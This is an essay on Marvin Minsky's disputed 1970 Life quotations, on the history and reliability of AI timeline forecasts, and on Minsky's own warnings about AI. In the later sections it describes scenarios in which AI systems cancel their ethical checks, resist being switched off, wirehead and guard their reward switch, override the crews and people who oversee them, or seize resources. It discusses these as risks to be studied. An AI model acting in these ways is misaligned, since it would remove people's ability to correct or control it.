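# Marvin Minsky on Superintelligent Machines, Humans as Pets, and AI Timelines

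## What did Life magazine report Minsky as saying in 1970, and did he say it?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist, and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1951 he built the SNARC, an electronic network that learned by reinforcement. According to Shells and Pebbles' *Marvin Minsky and the Missing Quotes* (2024), it was the world's first neural network simulator, and it kept working towards its goal even with fuses blown and wires pulled. In 1955 he joined John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon in proposing a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves". Histories of AI usually begin with this workshop, held in the summer of 1956. Minsky and McCarthy later founded the AI group at the Massachusetts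 Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 1969 Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

The last item on the Dartmouth list, self-improvement, became central to how people think about the future of AI. A self-improving machine redesigns itself or its successors so that each version is better at making the next. Many writers see this as the likely route from a human-level machine, which can do roughly all the intellectual tasks an ordinary person can, to a superintelligent machine, which far exceeds people in most or all intellectual abilities.

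AI programs in 1970 were nowhere near either. They did well on small, closed problems, where a computer could try every possibility. In an interview for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, one of the early researchers explained why this fails in chess. A player has about 30 possible moves and the opponent about 30 replies, which makes roughly a thousand possibilities after two moves, a million after four and a billion after six. Programmers used rules of thumb to cut down the search, with respectable results. In 1972 Steve Coles, editor of the SIGART Newsletter, a bulletin for AI researchers, rated the best chess program at about 1500 on the U.S. Chess Federation's scale. The average player stood at 800, a master at 2200 or more, and Bobby Fischer at 2824. Coles thought programs lagged because they still completely lacked abstraction, generalization and learning.

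### The forecast

On 20 November 1970 the American weekly Life published Brad Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The robot, whose name was actually spelled Shakey, was a box on wheels with a camera on top, controlled by a computer in a nearby room. In the article, a scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. The robot searches several rooms and finds the platform. It cannot climb up, so it fetches a ramp, rolls up it and pushes the block off. Darrach took this as proof that machines can think, and then turned to Minsky for what would come next.

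He writes that Minsky "recently told me with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". It would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", tell a joke and have a fight. It would then "educate itself with fantastic speed", reaching genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

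Taken literally, this puts a human-level machine between late 1973 and late 1978, and a superintelligent one perhaps a year later. The list of abilities is more demanding than it looks, since greasing a car takes hands and eyes as well as a mind, and office politics takes a good understanding of other people. The machine in this quotation gets smarter by quickly teaching itself. The idea of a machine redesigning itself appears only later in the article, where Darrach credits it to a group of people.

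Darrach checked the forecast with other researchers. He reports that many found Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful" and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but that all agreed such a machine would come. That makes the field sound more united than it was, either because Darrach talked mostly to optimists or because he left the others out. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Only 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

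### The argument about control

Much of the rest of the article is about what happens once people have built such machines. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying, "Man's limited mind may not be able to control such immense mentalities." The argument for this runs over several pages, and only part of it is in Minsky's quoted words.

1. Computers become autonomous. Here Darrach relies on other people. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, was trying to get a computer to write its own chemistry programs, and he expected the method to work in any field. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher, argued that any system that does one thing after another has to choose among its options, and so has free will.

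2. Society comes to depend on them. Economic planners hand over decisions because the economy has become too complicated, the Department of Defense because machines react faster, and diplomats because machines can simulate the Soviet state. Darrach tells this in his own voice and cites only unnamed "experts" and "scientists".

3. Nobody can be sure that the machines will decide in people's interests. This is Minsky in paraphrase: there is no guarantee unless people provide one, and providing one will be hard, since people cannot even guarantee that their own decisions serve them well.

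4. Ethical instructions do not hold. Programmers could make a computer test its decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous computer could write another program that cancels the test. It would need no malice to do this, only enough inventiveness to get round a restraint. Darrach names no speaker here. Life nevertheless printed the phrase about malice as a page heading with a quotation mark after it, as though somebody had said it.

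5. Computers design better computers. Darrach credits this to "the men at Project MAC", the MIT computing project where Minsky worked. A computer that can program a computer will soon lead to one that can design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". This is self-improvement in the strict sense. Minsky's own quoted comment is a single sentence: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control."

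6. Monitoring fails. The larger computers are already hard to keep track of, and future ones may be too complex. This is Darrach again, with no source.

7. Switching the machine off costs too much. Here Darrach quotes Minsky directly. Turning off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is "like cutting off its food supply". The Russians, Minsky goes on, are only about three years behind in AI, and with the American system off they would have the country "at their mercy".

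8. People lose control for good. Darrach imagines a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear arsenal that puts its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Then he quotes Minsky: "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." People would survive "at their sufferance", and then comes the line that made the article famous: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

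In context, the pets remark is a warning about one possible outcome, and a relatively good one. People who quote it tend to leave out the advice that comes right before it. In Darrach's paraphrase, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert believed that researchers had to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of systems that society needs to survive.

The seventh step is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if the machine is neither hostile nor very clever. If a country cannot run without its computers and has a rival waiting to take advantage, its leaders will leave a system on even when they doubt it. The fourth step is weaker. Darrach shows that an autonomous machine could cancel its ethical instructions but hardly explains why it would want to. Creativity does not supply a motive, and the only one Darrach offers comes in the last step,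 where the machine cares more about efficiency than about people.

Near the end of the article, Minsky says he has warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, "again and again" that the field was entering "very dangerous country". When Darrach asks whether circuits might replace the human brain, Minsky also answers "And why not?" and calls the brain a computer that "happens to be made out of meat".

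### The case against the quotations

Minsky denied the forecast as soon as he saw it. Muehlhauser quotes two historians of AI on this. Daniel Crevier wrote in 1993 that Minsky "vehemently denied having made" the three-to-eight-year statement and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck wrote that he was so worked up that he produced a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach had attributed to him. Decades later, he told David Stork (1998) that the quotation was "made up", in an interview for *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the computer in the film *2001*.

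Minsky's denial is more credible because he objected in 1970, before the forecast had failed. By the 1990s he had an obvious reason to disown it, since it had failed some twenty years earlier.

His memory of what he did believe in 1970 is less reliable. He told Stork that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who used to say that with hard work an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no example of Minsky using that line before 1981, and no similar remark by McCarthy before 1977. Minsky may have held the view in 1970, or he may have adopted it later and misremembered when.

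The most damaging testimony against Darrach's article comes from Bertram Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project who spent a lot of time with him. Raphael told McCorduck that Darrach wrote about seeing the robot hurry from office to office, but that the team was changing computer systems at the time and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also complained that many direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

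Other records partly support Raphael's account. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1967 – "Shakey"*, a page on the robot's history, Shakey pushed a box off a platform with the help of a ramp on 7 October 1969, and the typed command was almost word for word the one in Life. The Life article came out thirteen months later. The same page quotes Raphael's 1976 book, which dates the first version of the robot to late 1969 and a second version, with nearly everything but the vehicle replaced, to the end of 1971. This fits his account that the system was in pieces during Darrach's visit, though Raphael is the source for both. If he is right, Darrach described a real event as though he had watched it. He could likewise have turned the gist of his conversations with Minsky into direct quotations.

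Darrach was also careless. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He gave Minsky's age as 42, although Minsky had turned 43 in August, so either the interview was some months old or Darrach got the age wrong. These mistakes show that nobody checked the article properly, but Darrach could still have quoted Minsky correctly. His exaggerations are more worrying. Darrach thought that with the right equipment Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, and even decide to lay plank bridges over crevices. According to Crevier, the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

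### The case for them

Darrach claims to have heard these things from Minsky in person, apparently more than once. None of the denials that Crevier, McCorduck and Muehlhauser describe includes a claim that the two men never talked. Even if Raphael's complaint is right, some of the quotations could be real, since a reporter can only take a remark out of context if someone made it.

The journalist John Horgan recalls in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances", and to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said. Minsky may have said "three to eight years" to Darrach as a provocation or a best case, and been sincerely furious when Life presented it as a serious prediction. Darrach would then have reported the words correctly but misunderstood what Minsky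 meant. This is only a guess, but it would explain why both men seemed so sure of their version.

Some of what Darrach printed does sound like Minsky's signed work. In a 1966 article for Scientific American, Minsky wrote that programs able to improve themselves would set off a rapid process of evolution. But he added that it was hard to say how close that point was, whereas the Life article gave three to eight years. His earlierLife-independent forecasts also gave longer timeframes, "within our lifetime" in 1961 and "within a generation" in 1967. Minsky did believe that a machine would quickly surpass people once it reached a certain level, but nothing he is known to have published by 1970 supports the dates in Life.

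Others in the field had similar ideas. The British mathematician I. J. Good had been writing since 1959 about machines that would design better machines and bring on an "explosion". In 1972 the SIGART Newsletter reported Good's belief that a machine better than people at every kind of thinking would follow within five years of a program that could beat the world chess champion. Darrach could have heard talk like this from almost anyone in the field and attributed some of it to Minsky, its best-known member.

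One detail in the Life article fits badly with the forecast. Darrach reports that Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year "crash attack" on the problem of learning, in which they would try to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it takes a page of instructions to explain to the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. If Minsky had set aside two years for nursery rhymes, he is unlikely to have been certain that a machine would read Shakespeare in three, though an optimist might more plausibly have predicted it in eight.

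The forecast is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed. It is safe to cite as something that Darrach reported and Minsky denied, but not as Minsky's considered prediction, which is how people often cite it.

### The pets remark

It is less clear whether the denial also covers the pets remark. Crevier ties the denial to the forecast, as does Muehlhauser in his account of the interview with Stork. McCorduck writes of "quotations", in the plural, but doesn't list them. The rebuttal may have addressed the pets remark, or Minsky may have let the remark pass, either because he had said it or because a joke bothered him less than a predicted date.

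A 2001 American Heritage article on the failed promises of AI gives a second version of the remark. It quotes Minsky's 1967 forecast and has him add, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." If he said that in 1967, the joke was his, he used it more than once, and Darrach probably heard it from him. But the magazine cites no source for the line, and the passage that Muehlhauser quotes from Minsky's 1967 book contains nothing like it. The ten years may be a misremembering of Life's three to eight, and the line could just as well be the Life quotation, changed by thirty years of retelling.

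The line about meat has a similar problem. People connected the phrase so closely with Minsky that, after his death in 2016, the science website Edge titled a remembrance of him *Marvin Minsky’s Marvelous Meat Machine*. That makes it likely that he talked this way, but a famous magazine article can also help lead people to associate a phrase with a person.

Minsky's rebuttal could settle most of this, since it would show which quotations he rejected and perhaps what he remembered saying instead. In 2016, Muehlhauser's list of unanswered questions included whether anyone still had a copy and what it said. No copy appears to be publicly available. If one survives, it is probably among Minsky's papers, in Life's files, or with one of the colleagues who were angry about the article at the time.

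## When did Minsky expect human-level machines, and what do his forecasts show about predicting AI?

Nobody disputes that Minsky made several statements about the arrival of human-level machines. He gave rough deadlines in the two from the 1960s but not in the later ones.

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky said he was "very optimistic" about machines solving intellectual problems, and added, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." The word "may" makes this forecast hard to score. The natural reading is that Minsky expected to see it happen, but he died in 2016 before it did. Some of his younger listeners may still be alive, so a generous judge could leave the forecast open.

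A panel discussion from the same year, quoted by Muehlhauser, suggests where the optimism came from. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it only had more memory. He also offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky evidently believed that the field lacked good programs, not fast computers. He probably underrated the importance of speed. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704, and today's best AI systems need far more computing power than a phone has.

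Minsky made a firmer forecast in 1967. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed. "Few compartments" allows some exceptions, but machines in the mid-1990s still could not hold a conversation or recognise everyday objects. An online course list, *Overly optimistic AI claims*, also marks the forecast as wrong, noting that a generation later the field was deep in its second "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest.

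By 1981 Minsky was using McCarthy's line, "four to 400 years", to answer the question of when human-level machines would arrive. In 1977 McCarthy had joked that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take five to 500 years. The joke reflects a real difficulty, since nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. The 1981 range is so wide that only a human-level machine before 1985, or none by 2381, would prove it wrong.

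In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) expected researchers to need "a long time" to understand common sense well enough to build a machine that was a person's equal. A few lines later he called it lucky that the choice of whether to build machines better than ourselves would fall to "future generations". That is hard to reconcile with "within our lifetime", so his expectations seem to have changed, not only the way he expressed them. He gave no number of years to check, but the absence of such a machine more than forty years later is consistent with what he wrote.

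His last statement on the subject comes from a June 2014 interview in Madrid, where he had gone to collect a prize. According to the BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018), Minsky admitted that science was still a long way from a computer like HAL, but blamed only "a lack of economic and human resources". He was explaining the delay, not predicting a date, so this statement can't be scored as a forecast either. The field has since gained much more money and many more researchers, and machines have improved enormously, as Minsky would have expected. But new methods also arrived, so the last twelve years cannot show that money and people were all that was missing.

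Minsky never stopped believing that such machines were possible. In Madrid he said there was "something wrong with any claim to know, today" of basic differences between human minds and those of possible machines, repeating the last sentence of the 1982 essay almost word for word.

### Why he stopped giving dates

The 1982 essay also explains what had gone wrong. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that solved calculus problems at the level of college students and got an A on an MIT exam. Researchers needed until about 1970, nearly a decade longer, to build a robot that saw and moved well enough to do a child's task, stacking blocks and putting them away in boxes.

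Minsky explained that much expert thinking is simpler than a child's play. Slagle's finished program needed only about a hundred facts. Most were rules of algebra, and some were hints for guessing which of two problems would be easier. A child building a house out of blocks has to combine knowledge of shapes, space, time, support and balance, and no one had worked out how to give a machine all that. An expert can rely on deep but narrow knowledge, while common sense, the everyday knowledge people use without noticing, is broad, and nobody had written it down.

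This matters for forecasting because early researchers judged their progress by how hard a task was for people. Some of them believed chess held the essence of human thought, so a program good enough at chess would be most of the way to a mind. If Minsky was right about the blocks, success at chess or calculus was weak evidence of how much work was left.

Danny Hillis, who later founded a supercomputer company, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it in a state of "explosive growth". When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in demonstrations did not work on larger tasks.

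Minsky's caution was therefore fairly typical. Muehlhauser concludes from several histories of the field that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that afterwards few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. A second wave of excitement came in the early 1980s, but he thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. These systems were commercially valuable, and one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But in 1984 Fortune reported that Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought such systems largely used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

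Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate how wild the early forecasts were. Besides the Life article, the usual example is a prediction by Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving, and dealing with people face to face. His prediction was still too optimistic, but it was not obviously a forecast of human-level machines.

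### Ninety-five forecasts

Minsky's record alone cannot show whether experts in general are good at predicting AI. Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to find out in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of AI that was then called the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of the statements gave some indication of when human-level machines would arrive.

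Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint, rounded down, when someone gave a range. This works tolerably for narrow ranges, such as the Life forecast of three to eight years, which becomes 1975. It works badly for wide ones. Minsky's 1981 forecast of "four to 400 years" becomes 2183, which is surely not the year he had in mind.

The most common forecast was that human-level machines were 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 forecasts labelled "expert", 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Forecasters may favour that range because it lets them work on something important without being proved wrong before they retire, but it could also be an honest guess by people who have no idea. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The law failed,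 since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, though Minsky's "within our lifetime" sounds like an example of it.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the "expert authority" column in the public spreadsheet marked forecasts that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement rather than on a model or an argument. No column recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. The "expert authority" label applied to 62 entries. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others had forecasts both with and without the label, because they gave reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

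When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by occupation, he found differences between the groups. Researchers working directly on human-level AI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of their forecasts, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These differences do not show that the experts were right, since none of the groups had yet seen a human-level machine.

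Grace's list of mislabelled people includes Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported the Life forecast. So the forecast was in the original MIRI dataset under his name, and Armstrong and Sotala counted it as an expert prediction. They also cite Darrach (1970) as an example of people who thought AI was "just around the corner", without mentioning that Minsky had denied the quotation.

Armstrong and Sotala also drew a mistaken inference from the 15 forecasts whose deadlines had passed by 2012. The waits for AI predicted in these failed forecasts were distributed much like those in the whole set, which they took as a sign that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, objects in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that forecasts with short deadlines fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000,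 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. The failed forecasts have shorter deadlines on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the two sets have similar deadlines, then, habits probably did change.

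### The corrected dataset

AI Impacts later cleaned up the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers removed duplicates, forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, statements that were not about general intelligence, and surveys that the compilers had entered as one person's opinion. They also added some missing forecasts. The total fell from 95 to 65.

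Only six forecasts in the corrected set date from before 1980, and all six put human-level machines less than 30 years away, the median for the whole set. If early forecasters were no more optimistic than later ones, each early forecast would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be one in 64. AI Impacts concludes that the dates in the early forecasts were probably systematically too soon.

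That is reasonable, but the calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, and the first AI researchers knew one another and read one another's work. The description of the deletions also does not mention Darrach's entry. If that entry is still included, one of the six is a forecast that its supposed author denied making. Removing it would raise the figure to one in 32, about 3 percent, which would not change the conclusion.

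The set of 65 forecasts is narrower than its size suggests, because a few social circles supplied most of it. Muehlhauser sorted the forecasts into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75. The last number should almost certainly be 19, since he also writes that the first three groups make up about 70 percent of the total, and 46 is 71 percent of 65. The first three groups are a majority with either number.

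### The people who did not publish a date

The 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists gives a very different picture of early opinion. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the results, but it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Of the respondents, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. (The total is 101 because of rounding.) About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

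Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to the question about dates. The median was 50 years, or 2022, which was later than in almost every survey since. That median is imprecise, because the form seems to have offered only five choices, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 35 would have had to round. Even so, the respondents were not wildly optimistic. When Grace was writing, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. Now that 2022 has passed, only the 42 percent who chose more than 50 years could still be right.

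The survey's 63 respondents also far outnumber all the other early forecasters in the MIRI dataset combined. The dataset's original version nevertheless counted the survey as a single forecast, the same as Darrach's report of one conversation. It also accidentally listed the survey a second time, under the names of two other researchers.

The published forecasts were much more optimistic than the profession, partly because people who expect human-level machines soon have more reason to talk about them. A scientist who believes they are a century off will usually write about something else. *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong's first analysis of the data, adds that many early sceptics thought AI was impossible, so they gave no date to plot.

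The way people collect forecasts can make this worse. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A dataset of forecasts included Kurzweil's yes but left out Kapor's no. In another case, a group of people chose between AI within 70 years, much later, or never, and the dataset included only the first answer. AI Impacts estimates that surveys give dates up to about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

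Surveys of experts have their own bias, since people who think a field is about to succeed are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that researchers working directly on human-level AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Some of that gap could reflect knowledge rather than bias, and nobody has separated the two. More recent surveys try to measure who replies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and tested whether some groups were more likely to take part than others.

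Some early sceptics were eminent. Claude Shannon, one of Minsky's partners in the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines clever enough to take over were far off and might never come. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right. Muehlhauser thinks that, had he been around at the time, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading and some conversations with people like Minsky and Simon. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

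### Using the Life forecast against today's forecasts

People still cite the *Life* forecast as a warning, sometimes without mentioning Minsky's denial. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an undated list that refers to events of 2025, notes that he disputed the quotation's accuracy and context. A companion list from Keenable reports that "Marvin Minsky's 1970 three-to-eight-year forecast" went unmet but doesn't mention the dispute.

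This forecast is weak evidence against short forecasts today, because Minsky may never have made it, and most of his colleagues would have disagreed with it if he had. The 1967 forecast, which he published himself, is a better example of a founder of AI being confidently wrong. But it shows only that a brilliant insider can be wrong by decades. That is a reason to distrust narrow ranges, whether they predict early or late dates. Muehlhauser (2015) drew that lesson in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, and his own 70 percent range for human-level machines was 10 to 120 years.

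A better argument from history would be that forecasters always say "about twenty years" and never get any closer, which was roughly true in 2015 but does not fit the shortest recent forecasts. Muehlhauser noticed at the time that the median forecast had been moving back by about a year per year. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027, less than three years after publication. Others, including the researcher Ege Erdil, expect this to take longer.

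The evidence behind such forecasts is also much better than what Minsky had in the 1960s. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. It does mathematics far beyond the college calculus that Slagle's program could do.

Minsky's point about calculus and blocks is a more useful caution than his dates. Proving theorems and writing code, like calculus, are expert tasks, so a forecast of human-level machines based on them also needs evidence about the everyday tasks that people find easy.

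## What dangers did Minsky describe in his own writing?

Minsky described the dangers of intelligent machines in his own writing, so readers don't have to rely on the disputed quotations in Darrach's Life article. His warnings begin in 1966, four years before that article, and the fullest of them is an afterword to a science fiction story. They are more about people handing over decisions to save effort than about machines rebelling.

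### Machines that understand themselves

In his 1966 article for Scientific American, part of which the magazine reprinted fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky wrote that a program would need a rough understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement before it could improve itself substantially. With a model of its own workings, a program could treat its own improvement as one more problem to solve. The programs of 1966 could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs got past that limit, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin.

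Others published similar ideas at about the same time. A book by the mathematician John von Neumann, published in 1966, nine years after his death, describes a critical size above which machines could build ever more complex machines. Minsky's process could in principle begin earlier than the "explosion" that I. J. Good predicted, because it needs only a program that understands itself well enough, while Good's starts with a machine that already surpasses people.

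Minsky wrote little about control in the article. He called it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people "could retain some sort of control", and added, "assuming that we would want to". Either way, he thought the presence of superior minds would change human activities and aspirations "utterly". The magazine's word for this in 2016, "warning", is a little strong. Minsky treated the loss of control as a real possibility, but he did not explain how it would happen or say that it would be bad.

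By 1982 Minsky had doubts about letting machines understand themselves. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he suggested giving a program ways to examine its own mechanisms while they ran. A program might be too slow to keep up with itself, but it could make records and study them. Once machines were smart enough to understand what they found, he saw no special difficulty in giving them the "self-insight" to change and improve themselves, though he added that this "might not be so wise to do."

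Minsky did not explain why giving robots self-insight would be dangerous, but he gave reasons people might do it anyway. A robot with a long, important task may start projects it can't finish if it doesn't know what it can do, so sending it off without self-insight is also risky. To solve new kinds of problems, it may also need to understand how it already solves easier ones. Minsky concluded that any really robust problem solver might have to understand itself well enough to change itself.

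This is a dilemma because the ability that makes a machine dependable also lets it rewrite itself. People who want a safe machine have nearly as much reason to add that ability as people who want a powerful one.

The argument is weakest in its step from a machine understanding itself to changing itself. A robot can know that it is bad at climbing stairs without being able to redesign its legs, and engineers could let a program read its own code but not alter it. Minsky's point about new problems partly answers this objection, since learning a new method already changes a program in some way. He did not say how much access to itself a machine needs to learn.

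Minsky was sure that future generations would not build machines better than themselves "unless they find good reasons to". This is not very reassuring, because he had just given two such reasons himself.

### The pleasure switch

In *The Society of Mind*, his 1986 book on how simple processes could add up to a mind, Minsky described one danger of a mind having too much access to itself. If people could deliberately control their pleasure systems, he wrote, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, and that "would be the end of everything".

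When a mind succeeds at something, it feels pleasure, which strengthens whatever it did to succeed. Normally the only way to get that feeling is to do something useful, such as finding food or finishing a job. If the mind can switch the feeling on directly, doing so is easier than any job, so ordinary learning will lead the mind to do it, and each time makes the next more likely. The mind also has trouble noticing that anything is wrong, because the signal it used to judge how well it was doing now always indicates success.

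Minsky thought people were fairly safe from this because they see little of what goes on in their own minds and find it hard to change the parts that set their deepest aims. A machine with the self-insight he discussed in 1982 would lack the protection of self-ignorance unless its designers built in a substitute.

AI researchers now call this problem "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The immediate danger is that the machine becomes useless rather than hostile. But a machine that valued its switch above everything else would also have a reason to stop people from taking the switch away.

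### The genie

Minsky wrote an afterword for Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, which is about hackers who meet in a simulated world and hide their real identities from one another and from the government. A version of the afterword dated October 1984, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, begins with the question of how people cope with things they do not understand.

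His answer is that they use symbols. Suppose an architect invents a device that works like a door but looks nothing like one. If someone adds a knob and a sign that reads "EXIT", every visitor will know what to do with it. Similarly, users can learn from an icon on a computer screen what a program is for, but not how it works.

Minsky expected that people would describe what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He thought most people would be happy with this, because "no user really cares about how a program works".

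Minsky warned that the more methods people allow a servant to use, human or machine, the more likely they are to find out too late that it misunderstood their goals. He mentioned Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In Jacobs's story, a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation after a machine at work kills their son. They could have avoided this by saying how they wanted the money to arrive, but people delegate so that they don't have to spell out such details, and nobody can list every unacceptable method in advance.

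Minsky thought people deceive themselves when they believe they have clear wishes and merely struggle to put them into words. That belief assumes each person contains a simple self with "pure and unmixed wishes", a picture he called "pre-Freudian". Real people want things that conflict. Someone may want to stop smoking and also want a cigarette, and a machine ordered to do what that person wants has to decide which wish to follow. The machine will still face that decision however well people learn to give orders.

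Minsky's "ultimate risk" combines these problems with self-improvement. He thought that "greedy" and "lazy" people will be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and keep making themselves more powerful. They will do it partly for power and partly to avoid the work of deciding what they want. Minsky asked whether, if a genie offered three wishes, the first wouldn't be, "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most".

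The genie would then be choosing the goal as well as the means, even though the request sounds like a sensible way to avoid wasting the other two. The person who asked would also have trouble rejecting a wrong answer, because they did not know the right one.

Minsky wrote that with machines this powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours. He gave little argument for this. A small error would plausibly matter more as a machine became more powerful, especially if people had stopped checking its aims. But errors do not have to grow, since a machine that kept asking people whether it had understood them, and took their answers seriously, might correct its mistakes as it improved. Minsky needed to show that such a machine would be hard to build or that people would not bother to build it, and the afterword gives some reason to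 believe the latter.

### Four fictional machines

Minsky ended his warning with examples from fiction, and each goes wrong in its own way.

The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* exist to protect people, including from their own actions. The goal is good, but nobody set a limit on it, so the robots leave people with almost nothing they are allowed to do.

Minsky describes how Colossus, the defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel of that name, takes it upon itself to save humanity from an enemy that nobody suspects. Such a machine might be right about the enemy, but it has given itself the authority to act, and people who cannot see the threat cannot judge whether the response is worth the harm it causes.

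HAL, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, keeps the mission that people gave it. But it concludes that they cannot properly appreciate the mission, and it no longer accepts the crew as judges of how to carry it out.

The Mailman in Vinge's story is a program with ambitions of its own. It sends its messages by teletype, and the other characters take it for an unusually secretive hacker. Minsky explains that it "cannot spare the time" to put on a simulated body. In the novella it grew out of a government security project that somebody left running, so it also illustrates how a little carelessness can have large results.

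Only the Mailman clearly acts in its own interest. The other machines act, at least by their own account, to benefit people or to serve a purpose that people gave them. Someone watching only for malice would probably not notice the others until late.

### The Riemann hypothesis

According to the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Minsky suggested that an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of Earth's resources and build supercomputers to help. This is the most famous danger credited to him, but it appears in neither the 1982 essay nor the afterword.

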